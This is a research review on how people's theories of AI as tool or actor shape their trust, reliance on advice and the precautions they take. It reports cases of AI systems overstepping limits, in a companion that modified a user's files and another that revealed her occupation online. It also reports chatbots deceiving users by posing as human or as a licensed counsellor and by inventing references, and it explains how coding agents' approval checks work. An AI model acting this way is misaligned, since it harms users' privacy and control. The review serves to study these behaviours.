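- **Autonomous.** Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, Corion turned itself on, gave up its calculations and read about wind and heat instead.
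- **Not autonomous.** Corion cannot turn itself on. It stayed off when the breeze came, until someone needed a new calculation.
- **Sentient.** Corion has moods and emotions. It felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards.
- **Not sentient.** Corion has no senses or emotions, and felt nothing when the breeze came.

Everyone then read the same story about Corion's day at work, in which the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

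Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 (741 and 1,451 people) used all four combinations of the two. In Experiment 4 the researchers also removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, in case the words themselves influenced people.

| Outcome | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous (Experiments 1, 3 and 4) | Effect of describing Corion as sentient (Experiments 2, 3 and 4) |
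|---|---|---|
| How much mind Corion has | Higher each time | Higher each time, and by more |
| How harmful AI in general may be | Higher each time | Higher in Experiment 2, no effect in 3 or 4 |
| Moral consideration for AI in general | Higher, though one of two measures fell just short of significance in Experiment 3 | Higher, though one of two measures fell just short of significance in Experiment 2 |
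| Support for banning advanced AI | No effect | Higher in Experiment 2, lower in 3, no effect in 4 |

The effects on perceived mind were large. Autonomy raised it by about 28 points on a 0–100 scale in Experiment 1, and sentience raised it by about 45 points in Experiment 2. The effects on perceived harm were much smaller. Autonomy raised it by about half a point on a seven-point scale in Experiment 1. In Experiment 4, the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings of harm.

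Moral consideration covered whether AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment. It was lowest when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient. In Experiment 4, either capacity alone raised it, and having both did not raise it significantly further.

### Why the difference matters for caution

People who read that Corion was autonomous tended to assume it was also sentient, and vice versa. In Experiment 1, participants read nothing about Corion's feelings, but those who read that it was autonomous rated it about 30 points higher on sentience. In Experiment 2, those who read that it was sentient rated it about 37 points higher on autonomy. Most of this effect disappeared in the later experiments, where participants read about both capacities.

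Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people find a sentient machine threatening because they expect it to be autonomous too. This could explain why sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where the description left open whether Corion could act by itself. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 gave the idea some support. The researchers also considered whether news coverage had changed people's reactions, since they ran Experiment 3 after ChatGPT's release.

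If the bookkeeper thinks her agent can change its own goals, she has a reason to limit which folders it can open. If she thinks it has feelings, she has a reason to treat it considerately, but that does nothing to protect her files. She might even hesitate to restrict it or interrupt its work, though these experiments did not test that. The actor view concerns an agent's goals, not its feelings. Researchers who ask people whether an AI is "human-like" mix the two beliefs and could miss opposite effects on caution.

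The results for autonomy weakly support the prediction that people who see AI as an actor have a reason to guard against it. The questions about harm were about AI in general, including its effects on future generations, not about whether Corion might damage anything belonging to the participant. And people who saw more potential for harm because of Corion's autonomy did not become more willing to ban advanced AI.

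These experiments also do not separate the effect of folk theories from the effect of actual autonomy. Participants read as fact that Corion could abandon its work and choose a new goal, so anyone who became more worried may just have been responding to that ability.

### When only the wording changes

There is little direct evidence on whether humanlike language about AI misleads people by itself, though its critics often assume it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, reports that few of the studies it covers directly vary humanlike framing, which makes its effect hard to estimate.

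*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 954 people chose between pairs of fictional products, such as two personal assistants or two drones. The researchers described one product in each pair, selected at random, in humanlike terms and the other in mechanical terms. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the one described in humanlike terms 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They chose recommendation systems and personal assistants more often when the descriptions were humanlike, but chose a legal product called Judy less often. Some participants said they had picked the product that could do less damage if it failed. Everyone had to choose one product from each pair, so the results can't show whether anyone trusted either product enough to use it. In later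 work, Chen and colleagues also measured what people believe about AI and whether they follow its answers.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans between January and May 2026 to read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version with humanlike language, and the other half got a version from which the researchers had removed it. For example, the first version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to the mechanisms behind them. A separate group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. The final sample was 815 people.

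Before and after reading, participants answered questions about the risk of losing control of AI, the replacement of human workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. Humanlike wording had little or no effect on any of these views. The articles about AI's dangers changed people's views substantially in one sitting, so fixed opinions don't explain why the wording had so little effect.

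These results are compatible with those from the videos. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, whereas Chen and colleagues' narrator made different claims in each video. The two studies also measured different things. Hou and colleagues did not ask participants to rate a list of mental capacities, so the humanlike wording could have changed beliefs about AI's mind without changing opinions about responsibility or control. Still, the comparison suggests that claims about what AI is or does have more influence than humanlike verbs. The "AI employee" label in the experiment on managers also came with claims, including that the AI had been on the manager's team for six months.

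Another experiment, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), had 149 Indian and American participants write essays with AI assistance. Some of them first saw an overview of values that the researchers had attributed to the AI. On average, seeing the overview reduced the share of the final essay that came from the AI by 20%. Using less of the AI's text limits its influence on the essay, though it doesn't show that participants checked the text they used. The overview gave participants a specific reason to hesitate over the AI's suggestions, much as the machine video gave its viewers a reason to expect contradictions.

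### Beliefs, trust and access

These experiments mostly measured how much mind people saw in AI, how they felt about it, how harmful they thought it was and how much they said they trusted it. The behavioural measures were whether participants gave the same answer as Theta, how they handled its responses, and how much AI text they kept in an essay. Theta could only answer questions, and Corion did not exist. Participants never had to decide whether to let an AI open their files or send a message for them, and they could not lose anything important by failing to check its work.

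An experiment can give people something to lose without putting their files at risk. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points, exchangeable for money, and decided how many to send to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI chose how many to return. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximize its own points. The number they sent therefore measured how much they were willing to entrust to it, which is closer to granting access than a rating of trust is.

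That study varied how humanlike the AI's design was, not how it was described. The humanlike design made the AI seem more human, but its effects on trust and engagement differed between countries. To test whether descriptions affect the precautions people take, researchers could show Chen and colleagues' videos to people who are about to set up the same agent. They could then record which folders people connect to it and whether they check the finished work.

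## Whether people who see a mind in AI follow its advice more

Researchers can also ask people about their existing beliefs about AI and record whether they follow its advice. In the most direct study of this kind, people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice, and people who credited it with more feelings took less. Those who saw it as more conscious did not take more. The study measured advice-taking by whether people changed an answer to match the AI's, which can be sensible or careless depending on whether the AI is right.

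### Guessing populations with ChatGPT

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) recruited 500 American adults in July and August 2024 for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* and analyzed the results of 410. Most of those excluded had failed questions that tested whether they were paying attention to the advice.

Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the participant saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. The advice came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

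Participants disagreed with the advice on 39% of the questions, and switched in 58% of those cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this measure the switch fraction:

Switch fraction = times a person switched to the AI's answer ÷ times the person first disagreed with it

This measure is stricter than counting how often a person's answer matches the AI's, because someone who gives the same answer may have known it already.

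Participants also rated ChatGPT's mind, half of them before the questions and half after. They rated how conscious it was from 1 to 100. They then rated how capable it was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning, deciding and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt. These two categories are close to perceived agency and perceived experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and 43% of participants chose the lowest possible rating for consciousness.

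### Intelligence, feelings and consciousness

People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. Among those who saw little or no experience in it, a 10-point higher intelligence rating was associated with about 3 percentage points more switching. But among people who rated its intelligence similarly, those who credited it with more experience tended to switch less.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs that a system will get facts right, whereas they may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased. They did not test this explanation, and they point out that feelings might count in an adviser's favour on questions about relationships.

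The researchers' main question was about consciousness, because critics often worry that people who think an AI is conscious will trust it too much. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to switch slightly less (correlation −0.10). This result is just significant by an ordinary test (p = 0.043). But the researchers had planned for 200 participants and recruited more after finding the result inconclusive. Checking the data repeatedly makes it easier to get a low p-value by chance.

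They therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor can provide evidence against a link, whereas a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect one.

The Bayes factor for a correlation in either direction, compared with no correlation, was 0.47. The data were therefore about twice as likely if there was no correlation, which is too small a difference to settle the matter. For a positive correlation compared with none, the Bayes factor was 0.02, so the data were about 50 times as likely if there was none. People who see consciousness in ChatGPT therefore probably don't follow its advice more than others do, though they may follow it slightly less or about equally often. The test can't distinguish a correlation of zero from a tiny positive one such as 0.01, but a correlation that small would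 hardly matter in practice.

Consciousness may have shown no positive link because ratings of it partly reflect the other two qualities. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to credit it with more experience and, to a lesser extent, more intelligence. If seeing experience in ChatGPT makes people less willing to follow its advice and seeing intelligence makes them more willing, the two effects could roughly cancel out. But the researchers measured consciousness with a single question, and people may have understood the word in different ways.

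### Why the cause remains open

The researchers measured people's beliefs but did not change them, so these findings don't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent makes people take its advice. The link could have other explanations.

There is little sign that taking the advice during the experiment made ChatGPT seem more intelligent, since people who rated its intelligence after the questions gave about the same ratings (60) as people who rated it before (58). But many participants had used chatbots for months, and good answers in the past could have led them both to think highly of ChatGPT and to follow its advice.

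Something else about the participants could also explain both their beliefs and their behaviour. People who often used companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and switched less, while frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri switched more. A participant who knew little geography might have switched often and been easily impressed by anything that seemed to know the answers.

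To find out whether a belief causes people to take advice, researchers have to change the belief. Chen and colleagues did this with their companion video, which led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models but did not significantly change how much they relied on the models.

### Following good advice is not carelessness

People who take more of an AI's advice are not necessarily taking less care, because the advice may lead them to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Stubbornly keeping the wrong answer would be the mistake in that case.

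*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research that separates trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what a person does, such as accepting or rejecting advice. Appropriate reliance is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and following only the correct advice. People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative.

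A person relies on an AI too much when she accepts incorrect advice, and too little when she rejects correct advice. Switching alone reveals neither, so researchers also need to know who was right. Colombatto and colleagues did not report the four possible outcomes separately, but their averages for accuracy, disagreement and switching allow a rough estimate:

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept own answer |
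|---|---|---|
| Own answer wrong, advice right | About 60% (appropriate) | About 40% (under-reliance) |
| Own answer right, advice wrong | About 57% (over-reliance) | About 43% (appropriate) |

Participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Because their overall accuracy was almost the same, each must have been right in about half of the disagreements. After switching, participants were right 63.1% of the time, so only slightly more switches went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

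*Knowing About Knowing* scores two kinds of appropriate reliance separately, relying on the AI when it is right and on oneself when it is wrong. A person who could always tell whether the AI was right would score 100% on both. Someone who ignored the content of the advice and switched to the AI's answer at random in 58% of disagreements would score 58% and 42%. Participants did hardly better, scoring roughly 60% and 43%.

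In this experiment, a participant who always switched to the advice would have got 62.5% of the questions right, and one who never switched 62.7%, so judging by results, taking more advice was neither careful nor careless. Switching only when the advice was right would have raised the score to about 82%, but participants had little to help them do that, because the advice came without reasons and nobody told them which answers were correct. If the advice had been right 95% of the time, always switching would have worked very well, and the people who doubted ChatGPT's intelligence would have made most of the mistakes.

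*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* measures harmful reliance by whether people accept a ChatGPT recommendation that is objectively wrong, and it measures acceptance of recommendations in general separately. The first measure comes closer to measuring carelessness, although a careful person can also accept a wrong answer if it is convincing and she has no way to check it.

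*Why we believe chatbots* defines trust in a chatbot as the willingness to accept and act on its outputs without independently checking them. Trust in this sense means being willing to skip a precaution. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study could keep an answer or replace it, but the task gave them no way to check it.

### Humanlike chatbots and stated trust

Several other studies link trust to how humanlike an AI seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) changed how a chatbot behaved and asked people to rate it. The 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, each had 18 exchanges with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

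For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the others, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Humanlikeness | Trust | Perceived competence |
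|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Every trait that made the chatbot seem more competent also made people trust it more. Affective empathy made it seem more humanlike, but not more competent or trustworthy. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people followed ChatGPT's advice more when they saw it as intelligent, but not when they saw it as having feelings.

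The traits were not cleanly separate, however. Instructions to show cognitive empathy raised ratings of the chatbot's competence more than ratings of its cognitive empathy (0.8 points against 0.3), so they may have increased trust mainly by making its answers seem better. A chatbot told to be incompetent may also have given worse answers, in which case people were right to trust it less. Kadambi and colleagues set the traits themselves, so their results are stronger evidence about causes than a correlation would be, but they measured only ratings and not whether anyone acted on the chatbot's advice.

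Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested a simulated financial adviser on 1,256 people, most of them American. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. After the adviser recommended an investment, participants rated how humanlike it was, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow the recommendation.

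The friendly style raised ratings of how humanlike the adviser seemed by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, the photo by 0.2, and the name by almost nothing. None of these features significantly changed trust. Yet people who found the adviser more humanlike, whichever version they saw, trusted its competence more (a correlation of 0.39) and its goodwill more (0.59). This may be because people who like AI find it both humanlike and trustworthy, in which case adding humanlike features would not increase trust.

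People who trusted the adviser's competence thought its recommendation less risky, but people who found the adviser more humanlike thought the recommendation slightly riskier overall. Reani and colleagues explain this with a statistical model in which humanlikeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust in the adviser's competence, but also raises perceived risk directly. The direct link was clear only among people whose self-rated financial knowledge was at least average. Humanlikeness also went with smaller gains in trust among people who considered themselves knowledgeable.

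If these links are causal, a humanlike adviser would most reassure novices, who are also the least able to recognize a bad recommendation. But the researchers caution that ratings from a single session cannot show which caused which. Their full model explained only about 7% of the differences in perceived risk, and participants did not have to invest any money.

### Would people check the answer?

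The study that came closest to measuring a precaution, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), asked people whether they would check what an AI told them. It gave 2,165 American adults scripted answers to 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Half only read the answers, and half also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and the risk if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it against other sources.

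*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyzed data from 1,485 of the same participants to compare generations. An earlier abstract, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, reports 1,530. Because the two papers use the same data, their agreement doesn't count as a replication.

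In both analyses, the voice made the system seem slightly more humanlike and its answers more accurate, but the word "I" did not make the system seem more humanlike. In the 2024 analysis, "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Neither the voice nor "I" had a general effect on whether people intended to check the answers.

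The subject of the question mattered much more than whether the AI had a voice. People were more inclined to check answers about health and medication than about cooking or travel. They were also more inclined to check when they thought a mistake would be risky, and less inclined when they thought the answer was accurate. A voice might therefore reduce checking by making answers seem more accurate, but any such effect was too small to detect.

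Older people were more likely than younger people to say they would check answers about health and medication, but less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, and Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, both rated the system's answers as less accurate than average, although Generation Z found the system less humanlike than average and Baby Boomers found it more so. So seeing an AI as humanlike does not always go with believing what it says.

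All the answers were accurate, as far as the researchers knew, so people who distrusted them were not relying on the system more appropriately, and checking would have turned up no errors. Checking is still reasonable, because users can't know in advance which answers are right. But the study recorded only what people said they would do. They may check less often in practice, because looking up a drug interaction takes more effort than ticking "yes".

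### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of these studies link a humanlike AI to greater trust and others don't, partly because "humanlike" covers several beliefs. In the 2024 analysis, Cohn and colleagues found that people who gave the system a higher humanlikeness score also considered it more trustworthy, even though neither the voice nor the use of "I" changed how trustworthy people rated it overall. But the score included a rating of the system's competence, so the link may come from seeing the system as competent. It is little evidence about whether people who think an AI has feelings trust it more.

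Stated trust also differs from reliance. Colombatto and colleagues' participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the population questions did switch more often (a correlation of 0.58). A survey of general trust alone would have suggested that people who see consciousness in an AI are more easily led by it, but participants' answers to the population questions suggest otherwise.

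*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. Participants discussed a donation with an AI or a human adviser, or received no advice. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but final donations did not differ across the three groups. The AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts on average (about £37 and £36), which helps explain why the two advised groups gave similar amounts.

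Finally, following an AI's advice is different from letting it act. In all of these studies, the AI could only make recommendations, and a person decided. If the bookkeeper thinks her agent is intelligent, she might accept its suggestion to file a lunch receipt under travel and also keep the agent out of the payroll folder, because an intelligent agent could do more damage if it pursued a plan she didn't want.

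We can't tell from Colombatto and colleagues' intelligence ratings which of these reactions to expect, because the ratings combine memory and knowledge, which someone who sees AI as a tool can easily accept that it has, with choosing, deciding and planning, which are closer to the actor view. Two users could give ChatGPT the same score, one because she thinks of it as an excellent reference book and the other because she thinks it makes its own plans. Both might trust its answer about the population of Colombia, but only the second would have a reason to keep it out of the payroll folder.

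## People who know their AI companion is software and still treat it as someone

The studies described so far treated each person as having a single theory of AI, which a description could change or a rating could measure. People who keep an AI companion, a chatbot they treat as a friend or partner, often hold two theories, that it is software and that it is someone. A user in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists".

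People who build their own companions are a harder test because they set the timers and write the instructions themselves. They also decide what the companion may do, so their accounts cover precautions as well as beliefs. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied what they call agentic AI companions, which remember past conversations, run while the user is away, send messages unprompted and use tools to act on files and online services. They examined the software in one study and interviewed ten users in another.

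### Who decides what a companion does

In the first study, Feng and colleagues read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects without running them. Four were companions, four were assistants for everyday tasks, one was designed as both, and three were components such as memory stores.

The companions and assistants were built in much the same way. In many of them, a timer called a heartbeat starts the language model when the user has sent nothing, and the model decides what to do. In a companion called pulse, it can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if the model rests, the program saves a short note about the quiet period and gives it to the model at later heartbeats, so the companion may tell the user about its afternoon. An assistant called Sentient uses the same idle time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has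 stored about the user.

The projects differed in how firmly they enforced limits. Sentient's code holds back notifications during quiet hours, whatever the model proposes. GAIA, another assistant, only instructs the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, which works if the model complies. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends the model's output to the user's phone unless the model produces a marker for staying silent. Users can't tell these arrangements apart by chatting, so someone may think the code enforces her limit when the model has only been told to follow it.

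### Ten women and their companions

The ten interviewees were women aged 19 to 37 whom the researchers found through public social media posts about their companions. Nine described the AI as a romantic partner and one as a friend and assistant. Six had no programming experience before they started. The women ran their companions on general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and had added memory files, timers and tools.

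Seven of the ten women had set up scheduled wake-ups. Nine had given the companion tools for acting on files, services or devices, which could include sending email, posting online or making purchases. Five had a way for it to observe their activity or surroundings. The researchers relied on what the women described or demonstrated and did not check the setups independently.

One participant, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without her asking, and she was moved that it had remembered. When the interviewer asked whether it made a difference that a program had triggered the search, she replied that "waking him up was programmed", but that what he then wanted to do "was something he decided at that moment".

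P10's two views are compatible. She applies the tool view to the timer and the actor view to what happens after it goes off. This fairly describes how the software works, since she had left the choice of activity open.

P1's account is harder to reconcile because her experience conflicts with her belief. She said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that her companion felt like a being with a soul. Knowing how she had built it did not remove that feeling.

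*Deco* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict in 16 of 17 people who spent a week with an app that turned a cherished object, usually a plush toy, into an AI companion. One participant felt guilty when she saw her toy alone on the bed, but told herself it was just an object. Then she read a complaint in the companion's diary that she hadn't come to find it that day. The participants were already attached to these objects, so the share is probably much higher than among people who use an AI agent for office work.

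### What they allowed and where they drew the line

Several of the women saw their companions as someone, and so gave them more freedom. P10 worked hard to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, which she saw as part of "his own life". P9 made a file where her companion could record its wishes, and rarely interfered with what it wrote. P3 deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, after her companion complained that it was too controlling.

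P10 stopped reading her companion's letters out of respect for its privacy, not because she thought it was competent or expected it to take the blame, the two reasons for taking less care that the "AI employee" experiment raised. But the letters went to real people through an account she had connected, and if one had contained her address, she might not have found out.

The same women also set limits. P6 let her companion use its established functions freely but required it to ask before spending money, for example on takeout. She said her reason was how controllable the technology was, not how close they were. When P9's companion revealed her occupation in a forum post, she had it delete and revise the post. After that she relied mostly on its habit of consulting her. P10 checked that a tool's permissions were acceptable before discussing it with her companion.

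P10 also refused her AI partner a camera because she wanted to look her best in front of it. She said that keeping all the images on her own device probably wouldn't change her mind. So seeing the companion as someone led her to withhold one kind of access and grant another, and the risk of a mistake or a leak had little to do with either decision. She added that she might consider a camera pointed away from her if the companion strongly requested it, which gives the software some influence over its own permissions.

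P1 set the firmest limit, restricting her companion to reading files, after it modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Feng and colleagues observe that enforced limits tended to follow such breakdowns. This pattern fits neither the prediction that people who see AI as an actor will guard against it from the start nor the prediction that they will leave everything to it.

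These interviews record both the women's theories and their precautions, which few studies do, but they can't show that one caused the other. The study had no comparison group of people who had built the same software and thought of it only as a tool. Feng and colleagues also looked for people who had sustained a relationship with a companion, so they would have missed anyone who had tried to build one and felt nothing.

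### Its choices and the software's faults

When something went wrong, the women mostly looked for a technical cause. P10 attributed failed wake-ups to bugs that she could leave for later. When P7's companion kept choosing the wrong tools, she suspected the length of her prompt, the model's performance or information overload. When P2's companion no longer sounded like itself, she suspected that the underlying model had changed. P6 was hurt when her companion failed to remember her, but she regarded this as an engineering problem and said, "He himself isn't like that."

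Feng and colleagues don't report a measure of blame, so this is a pattern in a handful of accounts. It also appears in *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 13 people who had companions on general-purpose chatbots. One participant could excuse a companion's glitches "because he's a digital entity", and participants generally saw model updates as something the company did to their companions.

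People who reason this way credit the companion for its thoughtful choices and blame the software for its failures. This helps them take care in one way, because a person who suspects a bug will look for a fix. But it can also hide the risk that an agent will change a file nobody wanted changed even when every component is working as designed. The agent can do this because it has the same kind of freedom that let P10's companion look up the school. P1's read-only setting removed that freedom, whereas a corrected prompt might not have.

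### Who was steering the conversation

People who talk to a chatbot may not know what instructions it follows. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat over several weeks with Day, a companion the researchers had made. The participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI, though it was instructed to present itself as human. They did not know that it followed one of two strategies, either pressing for more depth on a topic or getting "bored" and changing the subject. The researchers switched the strategy on fixed dates, so most participants encountered both.

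In interviews afterwards, participants reviewed their own conversations, then saw excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's goals for them and the psychological profile it had built. Before they saw the goals and profile, 11 of the 22 participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One felt "pushed" by its constant questions. Day did have goals for each conversation, although they came from a program the researchers had written. Someone who dismissed the feeling because software can't want anything would have understood the conversation less well.

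All 22 participants reinterpreted their conversations once they saw the goals, but participants still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". This is weak evidence that they still saw Day as an actor, because people talk about chess programs this way too. Their behaviour during the chats is better evidence. For example, one man knew Day was an AI but stopped feeding it absurd stories because "it felt like I was being mean to someone". *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) cites such reactions to argue that experience is "not simply overwritten by knowledge". But the guilt came before participants learned about the strategies, and the study doesn't show whether they would have treated Day differently afterwards.

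The limits people set with Day mostly concerned what they told it. Eight consciously held back personal information. One of them said he worried about being judged by the internet, not by the AI. Four others confided more because Day was not a person, and one expected it to take her secrets "to the grave". But the researchers could read the chats regardless of whether participants saw Day as a tool or as someone. They had asked everyone to chat as if in a coffee shop where anyone could overhear, and they later showed anonymized excerpts to other participants.

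Some participants switched between the two views on purpose. One usually chatted with Day as a friend, but switched to direct commands, which he called "tool mode", when he wanted more control. Another didn't want to balance the two views and compared Day to a calculator. After seeing the strategies, 12 of the 22 participants wanted settings of their own, such as a way to stop Day from probing when they were tired. The participants were mostly in their twenties and were recruited through personal contacts, and some said that being in a study had affected what they told Day.

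### Mixed explanations and blame

Yun and colleagues studied a chatbot with hidden goals, while *The Siren Song of LLMs* examined how people explain openly manipulative chatbot replies. Its 34 participants, aged 18 to 29, compared a manipulative and a neutral reply in each of eleven scenarios, such as one in which a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor.

The study describes three kinds of explanation. Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and others thought it was only predicting text. A third group agreed that it had no inner states but still described its replies as if it cared, wanted something or was disappointed. According to the study, people who think the chatbot is trying to persuade them may lower their guard as they would with a human, while people who think it is only predicting text may resist its influence but miss subtle manipulation.

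The study recorded whom participants blamed, but the link it draws between blame and these explanations is the researchers' interpretation of the interviews, not a correlation they measured. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery.

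The same people judged every scenario, so many of them must have blamed different parties in different cases. That is reasonable, because a fake licence looks like somebody's decision, while an invented reference looks like a malfunction. It also means that a person's general theory of AI, if she has just one, doesn't determine whom she will blame for a particular failure.

### What a questionnaire can miss

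A survey that asks people to choose between "tool" and "agent" would capture only half of what P10 thinks. The earlier survey of executives, which contrasted "coworker" with "tool", has this weakness. A rating scale can also miss part of a person's view. Many of Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible score for consciousness. P1 might well have done the same, since she said outright that AI has none, but that score would not have shown that she experiences her companion as a being with a soul.

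When asked directly, people may also give a more guarded account of a machine's mind than the one they use in practice. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), between two-thirds and three-quarters of the explanations people expected from a robot were in human terms, even when the robot looked least human. An earlier study that asked directly about robots' mental capacities found that people attributed them only to robots that looked fairly human. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some people object to the questions themselves. Lee and colleagues had to drop their items on humanlike qualities from the survey versions for two online communities because of concerns that the items implied AI was conscious.

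People's answers may also depend on when they are asked. Users in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) alternated between seeing their companion as a partner and as "just a machine", and a repetitive or templated reply could prompt the second view. Someone who filled in a questionnaire after such a reply might call the companion a tool, even if she had shared her secrets with it an hour earlier.

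Researchers could instead ask separately who decided when the agent would start, who decided what it did, and who should have caught a mistake. They could ask while the person is choosing permissions and record what she chooses. P10 could then answer "me" to the first question and "him" to the second, and the permissions she chose would show which answer she had acted on.

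## How developers approve what coding agents ask to do

The women who built their own companions set permissions occasionally, usually when they added a tool or after something had broken. Developers who use coding agents, which write programs and run commands on the developer's computer, may have to decide what to permit dozens of times a day. Several groups of researchers have studied how carefully developers make these decisions, but none sorted developers by whether they saw the agent as a tool or as an actor. Their results therefore concern precautions and why people skip them, and are only indirect evidence about folk theories.

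### A permission request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why her program fails a test. The agent reads some files and proposes a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as install a missing package. Before running the command, the software that connects the language model to her computer pauses and shows it to her.

If a developer allows a command once, it runs, the model receives the output, and she has to decide again next time. If she chooses to always allow it, the software also saves a rule that lets matching commands run without her approval. That rule can cover far more than the command she approved. For example, a rule that allows all Python commands lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files. If she refuses, the model usually tries another way to finish the task.

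A developer can also reduce the number of requests in advance. She can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can do little damage, or turn requests off and let the agent act without asking.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that since August 14, new sessions on the company's individual and team plans have instead sent actions to an automated check, which blocks those it classes as risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, so someone like the bookkeeper may now have to change a setting if she wants to approve each action herself.

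### Checking the code and checking the action

A developer who uses a coding agent has to check both the code it writes and the actions it asks to perform. She can read the code when she has time, and return to it later, in a diff, which shows the lines the agent added and deleted. To review an action, she has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work, whereas the managers who reviewed documents by an "AI employee" had the finished work in front of them.

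Developers cannot make up for a careless approval by reading the code afterwards, because a command can delete data or send a password file to a stranger without leaving any trace in the code. Requests also tend to contain little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays accompany file edits and whole plans, while the most common kind of request shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in the script to run.

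In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers both how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The survey ran in August and September 2026, and the researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and those that failed attention checks.

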